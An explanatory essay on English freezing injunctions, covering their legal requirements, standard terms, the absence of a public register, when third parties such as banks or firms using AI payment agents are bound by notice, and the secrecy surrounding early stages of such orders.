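# Detecting private freezing injunctions by machine when there is no public register

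## What a freezing injunction does and why software cannot easily find one

A freezing injunction is a court order that forbids a person from disposing of assets, usually up to a stated sum, so that whoever is suing them can still collect if the court awards money. Lawyers also call it a freezing order or a Mareva injunction. The party who asks for the order is the applicant, and the party whose assets it freezes is the respondent. English judges grant these orders in private disputes over debts, failed deals and alleged frauds, often without notice, meaning before the respondent knows of the application. A bank, exchange or other firm that knows of the order and helps the respondent break it may also be in contempt of court, which a judge can punish with a fine or prison. Payment software can check a customer's name against an official sanctions list, but England keeps no official list of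 freezing injunctions.

Suppose an applicant claims £5 million from a respondent, who disputes the debt. On Monday a judge freezes the respondent's assets up to that sum. On Tuesday the applicant's solicitors serve the order on two banks. On Wednesday an AI agent at a third firm gets an instruction to move £400,000 for the respondent. (An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as making payments, on someone's behalf.) Nobody has told the third firm about the order. The agent has no obvious way to discover that the order exists, and even if it had a copy, it might not be able to tell whether this payment would break it.

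The remedy dates from May 1975, when the Court of Appeal in *Nippon Yusen Kaisha v Karageorgis* stopped a respondent from removing money held in London banks. A month later the same court made a similar order, with fuller reasons, in the *Mareva* case, over ship hire paid into a London account.

Unlike English courts, US federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's assets before judgment when the claimant wants only damages and claims no interest in the assets themselves. The US Supreme Court held this by five votes to four in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v Alliance Bond Fund* (1999). The majority reasoned that federal courts inherited the powers the English Court of Chancery had in 1789, which did not include this remedy. Claimants can still try to have assets seized before judgment under state attachment laws.

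### What the applicant must show

In *Isabel dos Santos v Unitel* (2024), the Court of Appeal restated three requirements for a freezing injunction: a good arguable case on the merits, a real risk that unjustified dealings with assets would leave a future judgment unpaid, and circumstances that make the order just and convenient. *A Practical Guide to Freezing Orders*, by Dougherty, Clerk and Mackenzie, adds a fourth requirement, implicit in the other three, that the respondent has assets against which the applicant could enforce a judgment.

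The first requirement is not demanding. For forty years judges have used a formula from 1983, under which the claim must be "more than barely capable of serious argument" but need not have a better than even chance. In *dos Santos* the Court of Appeal decided that this is the same as "serious issue to be tried", the ordinary threshold for interim injunctions. Training slides from the barristers' chambers Kings Chambers (2026) now give the newer phrase as the test in place of the 1983 formula. To meet it, the applicant in the £5 million case only has to show a real prospect of winning. An agent that learned of the order would therefore learn very little about whether the respondent owes the money.

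Some lawyers are uneasy with so low a threshold. In *dos Santos*, Lord Justice Popplewell answered that judges should deal with the harshness of these orders through the other two requirements, as well as the exceptions in the order and the applicant's promise to pay damages. Foxton (2024), in *The Big Freeze*, a talk he gave while a judge of the Commercial Court, wondered whether that is enough, since the respondent may be unable to claim under that promise even after winning at trial. Saranovic (2017), in *Private International Law Aspects of Freezing Injunctions*, goes further and argues that the whole remedy favours claimants too much.

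For the second requirement, a "real" risk is one that is more than fanciful, and the applicant needs solid evidence of it. Direct proof that someone is about to hide money is rare. Dougherty and colleagues explain that judges usually infer the risk from the alleged wrongdoing, though an allegation of dishonesty is not automatically enough. It helps the applicant if the assets are easy to move. In a 2022 case about cryptoassets, the judge relied on how quickly someone could move them through many accounts.

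Because the judge often hears only one side, the applicant owes the court a duty of full and frank disclosure, which includes pointing out what the respondent would have said. A judge may discharge the order if the applicant breaches this duty. Foxton doubts that the duty always works well, because applicants overwhelm judges with long lists of objections, which he compares to the side effects recited in American drug advertisements.

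The applicant must also give an undertaking in damages, a promise to the court to compensate the respondent for loss if the court later decides that the applicant should. In August 2026, for example, a judge let a broker enforce the undertaking after the court had discharged the injunction against it, the Solicitors Journal reported in *Apollo XI v Nexedge Markets* (2026). The broker's application to change its regulatory permissions had stalled in the meantime.

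### The standard terms

*The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* (2025) replaced Part 25 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which governs interim remedies. Since 6 April 2025, rule 25.14 has required applicants to use the wording of an approved model order, adapted to the case, and to point out any changes to the judge. The other main safeguards are sworn evidence (25.13) and, for an order made without notice, an undertaking in damages and a return date, which is a later hearing where the respondent can contest the order (25.9). According to LexisNexis' *Interim and final injunctions*, the revision renumbered the rules and revoked the old specimen orders but was not meant to change the substance of the law much. A common template should make an English order fairly easy for software to read once the software has a copy.

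The central term is the maximum sum, which normally covers the claim plus an allowance for interest and costs. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Model Order for a Freezing Injunction* (2025), the respondent may deal freely with assets above that sum, counted at market value less any mortgage or other security over them. If the sum is £5 million and the order covers only England and Wales, a respondent with £5.6 million there can make a £400,000 payment because £5.2 million would remain. If the respondent has only £5.2 million there, the same payment would leave £4.8 million and break the order unless an exception applies.

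The worldwide version is stricter about English assets. A respondent with £3 million in England and £4 million abroad may not touch the English money, apart from the exceptions, but may spend up to about £2 million of the foreign money. An agent that sees only one account cannot work out that limit. The respondent has to disclose its assets to the applicant's lawyers, but a firm that only handles a payment would not ordinarily have that information.

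The exceptions let the respondent spend a fixed weekly amount on ordinary living expenses, usually £1,000 to £2,000 according to Dougherty and colleagues, and a stated or reasonable sum on legal advice. The respondent may also deal with assets "in the ordinary and proper course of business", and a transaction must be both ordinary and proper. A trading company that pays a regular supplier £400,000 every month could well be within this exception, but a first-ever loan of that size to a relative of its owner would be hard to defend. The bank details and the amount might look identical in both cases, so the agent would need to know what the payment was for and what is normal for the respondent's business.

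A copy of a freezing injunction may be out of date within days. The respondent and the applicant's lawyers can agree in writing to raise the spending limits or vary the order in other ways. The order also lapses if the respondent pays the stated sum into court or provides other agreed security.

The Ministry of Justice model order states on its front page, and again in paragraph 17, that anyone notified of the order who knowingly assists or permits a breach commits contempt. Banks may still set off money under facilities they gave the respondent before they were notified, and they need not ask what a withdrawal is for if the order appears to permit it. Both provisions mention only banks, so a crypto exchange or a payments start-up could not safely assume that they cover it. The applicant also undertakes to pay the reasonable costs that third parties incur because of the order, including the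 cost of finding out whether they hold any of the respondent's assets, and to compensate them for loss if the court so decides.

The terms of a worldwide order limit its effect outside England and Wales. There, it affects the respondent and certain of its agents. It affects anyone else abroad only if they are subject to the English court's jurisdiction, have received written notice at an address within it and can prevent a breach abroad, or if the courts of the country they are in have declared the order enforceable or enforced it. The order also allows a third party to comply with what it reasonably believes to be its obligations under the law of the place where foreign assets are.

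Stewarts' *Freezing orders under the spotlight* explains that the Court of Appeal held in 2025 that these limits restrict proceedings for contempt but do not prevent a claim for damages against someone who knowingly helps to defeat the order. The UK Supreme Court's case summary in *Lakatamia Shipping Company Limited and others v Nobu Su* (2026) describes the dispute, which involved a worldwide order made in 2011 against the businessman Nobu Su. In 2015 a sale of two villas in Monaco left more than €27 million in a Monaco lawyer's client account, and Su had the money sent to a company that his mother owned. The trial judge cleared the lawyer because of the limits abroad, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Su applied to the Supreme Court in February 2026.

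### An order against a person

A freezing injunction binds the respondent personally and does not attach to the assets. The applicant gets no security right, like a mortgage lender's right over a house, and no priority over other creditors, even if the respondent goes bankrupt. If another genuine creditor demands payment of a debt, the court will normally vary the order to allow the payment.

In a proprietary injunction, by contrast, the applicant claims to own particular assets already, such as stolen money or whatever the thief bought with it. If the £400,000 were part of such a fund, still having £5 million elsewhere would not help the respondent. Judges are also much more reluctant to let a respondent spend the disputed fund on lawyers, and the respondent must first show that it has no other money available. An applicant can seek both kinds of injunction together, and the courts have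 a separate model order for that.

A proprietary injunction may give software a specific account or crypto wallet to look for, whereas a general freezing injunction is directed at a person, the respondent. Its standard wording covers assets in other people's names if the respondent can deal with them as its own, so matching the account holder's name against the respondent's would miss some frozen assets. Judges are also unsure whether an order can reach the assets of a company the respondent owns or only the respondent's shares in it, which Foxton lists as an open question.

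### What the public record lacks

English courts publish many judgments and daily lists of hearings, and outsiders can obtain some documents from case files. But there is no general list of the freezing injunctions now in force that anyone could search by the respondent's name to find the sum frozen and whether the order still stands. The freezing section of the new *Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* has three rules, on scope, evidence and the form of the order, and none sets up a register.

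The applicant's lawyers decide whom to tell about a freezing injunction. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, they usually notify the respondent's banks and sometimes its suppliers, customers or other creditors. If the order ends, the applicant must take reasonable steps to inform the people it notified. The most current record of who is bound, and on what terms, is therefore likely to be in a solicitor's files.

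The agent in the £5 million case could search every public source on Wednesday and probably find nothing. The judge sat in private on Monday, and the return date usually falls 7 or 14 days after the order. The Ministry of Justice model order has an optional clause that keeps the order off the judiciary's website until 4.30 pm on that date. Some orders may appear there afterwards, but a posted copy would not show any changes the parties had since agreed. Similarly, a published judgment can show that a judge granted an injunction in March, but not whether it still binds anyone in June.

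There appears to be no official count of freezing injunctions. Foxton quotes one judge who put applications at about 20 a month in 1979, almost all of them successful, and another who spoke in 1986 of hundreds a year. The nearest modern figure is in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (2026), which records just over 60 urgent applications for injunctions. That total includes other kinds of injunction, covers only one group of London courts, and counts applications whether or not a judge granted them. The Ministry of Justice does publish official figures for orders that stop the publication of private information, in its *Statistics on privacy injunctions*, which it includes twice a year in *Civil justice statistics quarterly*. Even a yearly count of new freezing injunctions would not give the number in force, since some end within weeks and the one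 against Su has lasted since 2011.

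## Notice and what a third party must know before it is bound

A bank can be in contempt over a freezing injunction even though it is not a party to the case and had no chance to oppose the order. Under English law, its liability depends on what it knew. If the third firm in the £5 million case moves the £400,000 on Wednesday without knowing of Monday's order, it commits no contempt. Liability is harder to decide when a firm has heard something about the order, or when one employee knows of it and another makes the payment.

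### Actual notice, wilful blindness and constructive notice

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about cryptocurrency trades between computer programs, the Singapore Court of Appeal defined actual and constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge means that the person knew the fact. A judge can infer this from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have realised, but must still decide what this person knew. Wilful blindness, which means shutting one's eyes to the obvious, counts as actual knowledge. The law imputes constructive knowledge to someone when a reasonable person in their position would have known the fact. When the fact is a court order, lawyers usually call these actual and constructive notice.

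In *The Star Sea*, a marine insurance case of 2001, the House of Lords held that wilful blindness requires at least a suspicion that something is true and a deliberate decision not to find out. Someone who never thought to ask is therefore not wilfully blind, even if they were careless.

In the £5 million case, the bank that the applicant's solicitors served on Tuesday has actual notice, though it could have had actual notice without formal service. *Z Bank -v- D1 And Others*, a note by the barristers' chambers 7KBW on a 1993 case, describes a bank that knew of a Mareva injunction but kept operating the account. The bank was penalised even though it thought the order applied only if it named the bank or was served on it.

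Suppose another bank's legal department has opened the order but its payments team has not seen it. The bank has received the order, but whether it commits contempt by paying depends on how the law combines one employee's knowledge with another's act.

A payments company might see only an online post claiming that a court has frozen the respondent's money. The post might be false, be about someone else with the same name, or refer to an order that has since ended. It probably doesn't give the company actual notice, although a post with a copy of the order attached would come much closer. A reasonable compliance officer might have made enquiries, so the company could have constructive notice. If the company's officer believes the post and tells colleagues not to ask about it so that the payment can go through, the company is wilfully blind.

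A crypto exchange that has not heard of a freezing injunction has no actual notice of it. Constructive notice would also be hard to establish, because there is no list of injunctions that a reasonable exchange would have checked.

### When a bank is in contempt

English courts hold a third party in contempt only if it acted knowingly, so constructive notice is not enough. The leading case is *Z Ltd v A-Z and AA-LL* (Court of Appeal, 1982). A defrauded overseas company had obtained Mareva injunctions that affected accounts at several clearing banks. The parties settled, but the banks still wanted to know what such orders required of them. The court told them that once an innocent third party knows of the order, it must do all it reasonably can to comply. The order also releases a bank from its contractual duty to honour the respondent's cheques.

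Lord Justice Eveleigh said that a third party is in contempt if it knows the terms of the order and wilfully helps the respondent to disobey it. In his view, a careless bank is in contempt only if it was so indifferent that it was in effect defying the court. If one employee had the order and another made the payment, the bank is in contempt only if the person who received notice authorised the payment, or knew that it was likely to be made under their general authority and deliberately did nothing.

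Under that test, the bank whose payments team had not been told of the order is probably not in contempt if its lawyer forwarded the order promptly and the £400,000 left before anyone read the message. It is probably in contempt if the lawyer knew the payment was queued and held the message back until the money had left.

Later cases are not quite so lenient. In *Customs & Excise v Barclays Bank Plc*, Colman (2004) repeated his statement as the judge in the 1993 case that negligent contempt can still deserve a real penalty. An isolated breach might need no penalty if those in charge had negligently failed to give junior staff the right instructions and the bank had then tried to put the money back. Very culpable negligence that led to many breaches and large losses would often need a substantial penalty. In the 1993 case he had ordered the seizure of bank funds equal to the amount transferred,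 but suspended the order to let the bank put the money back first. His approach is in some tension with Lord Justice Eveleigh's view. The two may be compatible if the bank in the 1993 case meant to make the payments, knew of the injunction and was negligent only about its legal effect. A firm whose software had a copy of an order and kept making payments for weeks would be in a worse position than one with a single late message.

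A third party that hands assets to the respondent breaks the order only if it also has notice that the respondent will probably dispose of them in breach of it. Solicitors Journal's *Hold it right there* cites two Court of Appeal decisions from the late 1980s for this rule, *Law Society v Shanks* and *Bank Mellat v Kazmi*, which narrowed the cautious reading of the 1982 case. A firm that returns the £400,000 to the respondent's own account is therefore in a different position from one that sends it to the respondent's cousin. An unsure third party can ask the court for directions, and Mills & Reeve explain that the applicant normally pays for a reasonable request.

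### Two transfers at Barclays

In January 2001, Customs and Excise obtained freezing injunctions against two companies, Brightstar and Doveblue, that owed it large amounts of VAT. Both banked with Barclays. Customs faxed the Brightstar order to the bank at 12.33 on 29 January, and at about 14.30 Barclays made three payments totalling £1,240,570, including charges. The bank blamed "operator error". Customs faxed the Doveblue order at 11.38 the next day, and at about 14.00 Barclays paid out another £1,064,289.

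Doveblue used Faxpay, which let customers send payment instructions to the bank's payment centre without going through their branch. Barclays had begun to block Doveblue from using it, but the instructions arrived before the change took effect. The bank then tried to recall the money, but the receiving banks refused to return it. Customs later won judgments for about £2.3 million against Brightstar and £3.9 million against Doveblue, but found only £563,124 and £130,631 left in the accounts.

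Nobody alleged that Barclays had released the money on purpose, so Customs sued for negligence. The courts had to decide whether a bank with notice of a freezing injunction owes the applicant a duty to take reasonable care to protect it from loss (a duty of care). Colman held that it does not, because the bank had not voluntarily taken on any responsibility to Customs. The Court of Appeal disagreed, calling the relationship "about as proximate as one could imagine". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2006), the court was also influenced by the arguments that the orders would be less useful without such a duty and that banks could charge for their work. Barclays had asked Customs for £150 for each order.

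The House of Lords unanimously restored the first decision in June 2006. The court had compelled Barclays to act, so the bank had not volunteered for anything, and it owed its duty to comply to the court. Lord Bingham thought it unjust that a bank should risk millions of pounds, without reward, over an order it had no opportunity to resist. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a court order carries its own remedies and cannot by itself create a duty of care. *Fast freeze*, by Howell and Collins, adds that opponents in a lawsuit do not owe each other a duty of care, so the respondents, Brightstar and Doveblue, owed none to Customs. Lord Bingham found it strange that Customs could sue the bank that "allowed the horse to escape from the stable" but not the owner who rode it out. The judges also worried about other recipients of these orders, many of whom have far fewer resources than a bank.

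The applicant therefore bears the risk of a third party's honest mistake. A court can punish a deliberate breach as contempt, but *Freezing orders*, Litigation Letter's note on the decision, points out that contempt alone gives the applicant no right to compensation. The Court of Appeal's 2025 decision in the Su litigation allows a claim for damages, but only against someone who knowingly helped to defeat the order, so Customs could not have relied on it. Hogan Lovells reports that a Hong Kong court has followed the House of Lords in a case against the Bank of Communications.

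Howell and Collins suggest that a bank might still owe the applicant a duty of care if it gave detailed assurances about how it would handle the order. A brief acknowledgement is evidently not enough, because Barclays wrote to Customs that it would abide by both orders and was still held to owe no duty. But a firm might be wary of letting an AI agent send applicants long, confident replies about the controls just put in place.

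### The American rule and the English reform proposals

In US federal courts, Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists whom an injunction binds. It covers the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. All of these must have received actual notice, "by personal service or otherwise". As in England, formal service is unnecessary and constructive notice is insufficient. ("Agents" here presumably means people and firms who act for a party, and not software.)

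The requirement of active concert protects some third parties who know about an order. In *Blockowicz v Williams* (2010), a court had ordered the people who wrote defamatory posts to remove them, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce that injunction against the website's operator. The operator knew about the order and left the posts online, but had done nothing after the order to help the writers disobey it. A bank that carries out a transfer has acted, so it could not rely on this argument as easily. American courts will have fewer chances to decide the point for frozen bank accounts, since federal judges generally cannot freeze assets for an ordinary damages claim.

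England may soon have a clearer rule. The Law Commission, an independent public body that advises the government on law reform, recommends replacing civil and criminal contempt with four new forms in its *Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025). One is general contempt, which requires an intention to interfere with the administration of justice. The report expressly rejects recklessness as a basis for it. Another is breach of a court order, which does not require that intention, but the accused can escape liability by proving that the breach was an accident or resulted from an innocent mistake of fact.

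A third party that moves frozen money seems to fall under general contempt, an example Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gave when the proposals went out to consultation. If that is right, the negligent contempt of 1993 would largely disappear for third parties. But the Commission lets applicants argue more than one form of contempt at once, so an applicant might also accuse a bank of breaching the order itself. The bank in the Barclays case could then have pleaded accident, at least for the operator error. Prosecutors and applicants would still have to prove contempt beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge could still imprison someone for up to two years.

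### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

The *Quoine* case concerned a company that ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also traded on it. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update its own trading program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges. Few orders were left on the exchange. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade could not repay, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available. A program belonging to B2C2, another trader, sold it at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades.

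Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences was that the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 had seen the trades before they happened, so the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at the knowledge of the programmer, a B2C2 director called Maxime Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the court could trace its behaviour to Boonen's decisions. The court asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept that price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. It found that he had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and it rejected the defence. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether the mistake would have been obvious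 to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances.

Critics of the trial decision had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake made months later. Freezing injunctions raise the same problem, since a programmer working in January cannot know of an order that a judge will make in June. The majority answered the objection by extending the period in which knowledge counts up to the moment of the contract. If Boonen, or whoever was running the program, had learned of the mistake before then and let the program continue in order to profit, that knowledge would have counted.

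The reasoning applies fairly well to a simple payment program, such as one that sends £400,000 to a supplier on the first of every month. A judge could ask whether the people running it learned of the order and deliberately let the next payment go out. This is close to Lord Justice Eveleigh's test for a bank employee who knows that a payment will probably go out under standing authority.

An AI agent is harder to fit into this scheme. It may respond differently to similar messages, and no programmer has written down what it will do with each one. The company that trained the model, the firm that set up the agent and the employee who gave it the task could also each count as the programmer. The firm that runs the agent is the most natural choice, because it can receive the order and stop the payment. But it is still unclear what the firm knows if only the agent has read the message.

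Suppose the applicant's solicitors email the order to an address that the agent monitors. The agent files the message as routine correspondence and makes the payment ten minutes later. Lord Justice Eveleigh's test requires a person who received notice and then authorised or knowingly allowed the payment, and here there is no such person. One could still say that the firm has notice because it chose to have software open its post, just as it would if a clerk had opened the letter. The majority in *Quoine* quoted a warning that users of automated contracting would escape the law on mistake entirely if they could never have the relevant knowledge. A similar worry applies here, since a firm could avoid notice by making sure that no employee ever reads the post. Wilful blindness would probably cover a firm that did this on purpose.

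English courts do not appear to have decided whether a firm that set up its mailbox in good faith has notice of an order that only its software agent has received. It would be odd to treat the firm as having received nothing, or to find beyond reasonable doubt that it knowingly defied a judge when nobody there had heard of the order. A court could reasonably hold that the firm had notice and still acquit it of contempt, much as the law treats a bank whose legal department knows of an order but whose payments team does not. The agent's logs could at least prove when the order arrived and what the agent did with it.

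### Whether a register would create a duty to search

At present, a crypto exchange that has not heard of a freezing injunction is not bound by it. Some people might fear that a searchable register of these injunctions would remove this protection.

1. A third party is in contempt only if it knows of the order, and wilful blindness counts as knowledge.
2. Without a register, a firm that has heard nothing has no practical way to check, so its ignorance is innocent.
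3. With a cheap and reliable register, it could check any customer in seconds.
4. A firm that could check and does not has chosen to remain ignorant, and judges would come to treat this choice as wilful blindness, or would presume that the firm had notice.
5. To be safe, every firm that moves money would therefore have to search before every payment.

Third parties would have had to search for orders as well as obey the ones they knew about. Everyone who handles payments would bear the expense, for the benefit of a small number of private litigants. The applicant's undertaking to cover third parties' costs would not help much, since it extends only to costs that result from that applicant's order, so no undertaking would cover the thousands of searches that found nothing.

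The argument's weak step is to infer from a firm's ability to check that it chose not to know. Under *The Star Sea*, a firm is not wilfully blind unless it already suspects something, and the exchange has no suspicion about this customer. For the argument to succeed, judges would have to accept constructive notice as a basis for contempt, a large change that they seem unlikely to make of their own accord. In the Barclays case, the House of Lords refused to make a bank pay for mishandling an order it had received, and it would be surprising if courts were harsher to a firm that had never seen one. Still, skipping a search looks less reasonable as searches become cheaper, and an AI agent could run one before each payment at almost no cost.

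Parliament could remove the doubt by stating in statute that registration does not by itself give anyone notice. A register need not work like the land register, where an entry can affect a buyer who never looked at it. Such a clause would settle the position on contempt, but regulators and insurers might still come to expect searches as good practice. Financial firms already check sanctions lists, and a regulator can fine a firm that did not know it was breaking sanctions rules.

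The clause would also give firms a reason not to search. A firm that searched and found the respondent's name would have actual notice and would have to act on it, whereas a firm that never searched could pay without risk. A safe harbour could correct this by giving legal protection to firms that follow a set search procedure. A firm that searched properly and found nothing could make the payment without risking contempt. If it found a possible match, it could hold the payment briefly while it checked, and the customer could not sue it for the delay.

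This would most help the payments company that saw the post online. At the moment, if it makes the payment and the post was true, the applicant may accuse it of wilful blindness. If it refuses and the post was false, it may have broken its contract with the customer, because the protection that banks won in 1982 applies only if there is an order. A search would usually settle whether there is one. The exchange that had heard nothing would gain little, since it was not at risk to begin with.

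The protection would need limits. Suppose the court made an order on Monday, the applicant served it on a bank on Tuesday, and the register showed it only on Thursday. A search on Wednesday would find nothing, but the bank should not be able to rely on that result. The statute would also have to leave firms that never search no worse off than they are now. Otherwise judges might start to ask why a firm had not searched, and the duty to search would return.

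## Secrecy and how long it lasts

If a public register had shown the £5 million order on Monday afternoon, the respondent could have seen it and emptied its accounts before the applicant's solicitors notified the banks on Tuesday. Lawyers call such an early warning tipping off, which is also the name of a separate criminal offence in money-laundering law. The danger usually passes within days, but parts of a case can stay hidden for months, often for different reasons.

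### Four kinds of secrecy

Under *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025*, an applicant for an interim injunction normally gives the other side at least three days' notice. An applicant with a good reason can skip this, but must still take steps to tell the respondent about the application unless it reasonably believes that "secrecy is essential". Secrecy is no longer needed once the order has taken effect, and the applicant has to promise to serve the papers as soon as practicable. Judges do not always accept that secrecy is necessary. In *Hamza Lakhany v Danyaal Hasan* (High Court, 2025), a judge told the applicant to serve the application on the respondent first. The respondent emailed a short explanation from Pakistan, and the court made a worldwide freezing order the next day.

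A private hearing excludes the public, but the respondent may well be present. Rule 39.2 of the Civil Procedure Rules makes public hearings the norm, even if every party would prefer privacy. A judge must sit in private only if that is necessary for the proper administration of justice and at least one of seven grounds applies. The most relevant grounds are that publicity would defeat the object of the hearing, expose confidential information such as someone's personal finances, or be unjust to a respondent who has had no notice. Once the respondent has the order and can come to court, only the confidentiality ground is likely to still apply. In a 2024 judgment on The National Archives website, an applicant who already had freezing and proprietary orders asked for a later hearing to be held in private. The judge rejected both of its arguments, sat in public and continued the orders.

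People who learn what happened at a private hearing may still be free to publish it. *Practice and Procedure* (2006), a note from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, reports a case about Bournemouth's football club in which the court held that a ban on publication requires an express order.

Sealing a file stops outsiders from looking at the court's records. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Access to Public Domain Documents Pilot* (2025), anyone can look up a case on CE-File, the courts' electronic filing system, and see its title and which claim forms, orders and similar documents exist. A respondent already in litigation with the applicant might check that page every morning. The seal is no longer needed once it doesn't matter if the respondent learns of the application.

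A gag forbids people who already know about an order from telling others. It is usually aimed at a bank, which may feel obliged to warn its customer, and is no longer needed once the bank has done what the court wants. The Ministry of Justice model order contains no gag. On Tuesday, when two banks know about the £5 million order and the respondent does not, nothing in the standard wording forbids either bank from phoning the respondent. A bank that did this to help put the money out of reach would risk contempt. But an automatic message telling the customer that a court order had restricted the account could do the same damage by accident. So could an AI agent that answers customers' questions, if it can see the bank's legal notices and hasn't been told to keep them confidential.

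The barristers' magazine *Counsel* has likened these gags to super-injunctions, which forbid the press to report even that a case exists. *Practice Guidance* (2011), issued by the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, allows super-injunctions only in the rarest cases. Its example is preventing tipping off, where short-term secrecy lets the applicant notify the respondent of the order.

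### The timeline of an ordinary order

Suppose the solicitors in the £5 million case serve the respondent on Wednesday evening, a day after the banks. The law firm Blake Morgan recommends serving the banks first, so that the respondent cannot move the money before the banks learn of the order.

| Step | Who knows | What a member of the public could find |
|---|---|---|
| Application, Monday morning | The applicant, its lawyers, the judge and court staff | At most a case title or an entry in the list of hearings |
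| Grant, Monday afternoon | The same people | Probably nothing about the order |
| Service on the banks, Tuesday | Also the staff who handle court orders at two banks | Probably nothing about the order |
| Service on the respondent, Wednesday evening | Also the respondent, its lawyers and anyone they tell | Probably nothing official |
| Return date, usually 7 or 14 days after the grant | Also anyone in court, if the judge sits in public | The hearing, and perhaps a copy of the order on the judiciary's website |
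| Published judgment, weeks or months later, if ever | Anyone who looks | The judge's reasons and usually the sum, but no later changes |

For a day or so, the banks may know more about the case than the respondent does, because a third party served with an injunction can ask the applicant for the evidence the judge saw and a note of the hearing. The applicant must normally supply them at once.

The respondent learns of the order in less than three days, but the public may not learn of it for weeks. After Wednesday, the public remains unaware mostly because nobody has published the order, rather than because a judge has decided to hide it.

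Cases vary a good deal in how soon they become public. Judge Matthews granted a freezing injunction without notice on 28 February 2022 and continued it on 29 April, with a published judgment each time. *Post judgment worldwide freezing order* (Hill, 2026) discusses *Petrichor Energy v Bashar* (2026), a published judgment from a hearing that only the applicant attended. In Australia the public stage could begin much sooner because, under the Federal Court of Australia's *Freezing Orders Practice Note*, the return date is expected to fall within a day or two of the order.

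### Cancrie v Haider

Secrecy can also return more than a year after the respondent learns of the freezing injunction. In *Cancrie Investments Limited SARL v Zulfiqur Al Tanveer Haider*, Bryan (2024) had to decide whether to hide a further application from a respondent in that position.

Cancrie had acquired an Abu Dhabi bank's court judgment against Haider for 362 million dirhams, roughly £82 million, and sued in England to enforce it. Haider, who had moved to London, said he was the victim of a fraud that led to his wrongful imprisonment in the United Arab Emirates. On 18 July 2023 a judge made a without-notice worldwide freezing order against him for £88 million. At the return date a week later, Haider gave the court undertakings that continued the freeze. In July 2024 another judge replaced the undertakings with an order.

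EFG Private Bank, where Haider and his family had accounts and loans, had been on notice of the freezing order since the court granted it. Haider declared only a half share in a London property, which he valued at about £200,000. Cancrie suspected that he had much more, some of it at EFG in his wife's name, and asked the bank to confirm that it was treating those assets as frozen. EFG answered that it could not comment on any account without the client's consent or a court order. Cancrie therefore decided to ask the court to order EFG to disclose what it held.

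In July 2024 Cancrie asked Mr Justice Butcher to hear a combined application for disclosure and secrecy in private, without notice to Haider or the bank, EFG. He refused to do so in that form, and was sceptical about not notifying the bank. Cancrie returned in November with a two-stage version, which its lawyers described as standard practice in Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands. At the first stage it asked only for a seal-and-gag order, which would close the court file on the disclosure application and forbid EFG to tell anyone about it. At the second stage EFG could appear and oppose disclosure, still without Haider's knowledge.

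Bryan agreed with Butcher that the bank should have notice of the disclosure application. But he heard the first stage in private because a public hearing would have defeated its purpose. He made the seal-and-gag order on 15 November 2024.

The 2011 guidance, which law reports published in 2012, sets out the test for departing from open justice. The departure must be strictly necessary and go no further than its purpose requires, and whoever wants it must prove the need with clear and cogent evidence. The judge has no discretion, and must grant the departure if it is strictly necessary and refuse it otherwise.

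Haider had already had 16 months in which to hide assets, but Bryan said that someone may leave assets alone while he believes the claimant does not know about them. The danger is greatest when he learns that the claimant is looking. The judge also thought that EFG or one of its employees might feel obliged to warn the family. He found it properly arguable that Haider's disclosure fell short, but did not find that Haider had breached the freezing order.

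Bryan considered the seal-and-gag order the minimum necessary. It restricted what a bank could tell its customer, which he distinguished from restricting a newspaper's right to publish in the public interest. It would last only until the end of the disclosure hearing, when Cancrie would have to justify any extension and EFG could object. It also spared EFG from having to decide whether it had a duty to warn its customers. His one concern was that some minor breaches of confidentiality had already occurred, though he thought it very unlikely that Haider had found out.

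The court released the judgment on 28 February 2025, 15 weeks after the hearing, once the seal-and-gag order had expired. Haider already knew about the freezing injunction during those weeks, so listing it on a register would have revealed nothing to him, but listing the disclosure application would have tipped him off. EFG's own systems had to handle both, so an AI agent drafting the bank's letters to Haider could have mentioned the freeze, but mentioning the pending request for his account records would have broken the gag. A register would also have to keep the two separate, because marking Haider's entry "further application pending" would reveal the application even if the register published no documents.

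### What the public can obtain

Outsiders can obtain court documents in several ways, but none reliably reveals a freezing injunction. Rule 5.4C, *Supply of documents to a non-party from court records* (2011), generally entitles anyone to orders made in public and to statements of case, which set out the parties' claims and defences. The right broadly begins only once the defendant has acknowledged service, according to Mondaq's *Can non-parties obtain copies of documents from the records of the court*. It also does not cover orders made in private, as the New Law Journal explains in its report of *ABC Ltd v Y* (2010), and judges usually make freezing injunctions in private at first.

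The judiciary's website partly fills this gap. Since April 2019, when a judge sits in private or hides someone's identity, the court must post its order online unless the judge directs otherwise (Inforrm, *New rules on hearings, publication of anonymity and privacy orders*, 2019). Under the Master of the Rolls' *Practice Guidance* (2019), parties should draft these orders without any information that would undermine their purpose. Publication is partly manual. For example, the privacy order in *Mills & Reeve Trust Corporation Limited -v- Martin and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales) requires a court officer to email a copy to the staff who update the site.

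*Open Justice in the Modern Age*, an article in the Financial Remedies Journal, counts 716 anonymity orders on the site between April and late September 2025. Software could easily monitor the page, but it could not find an anonymous respondent by name. It would also miss any freezing injunction that the judge had kept off the site or that nobody had emailed.

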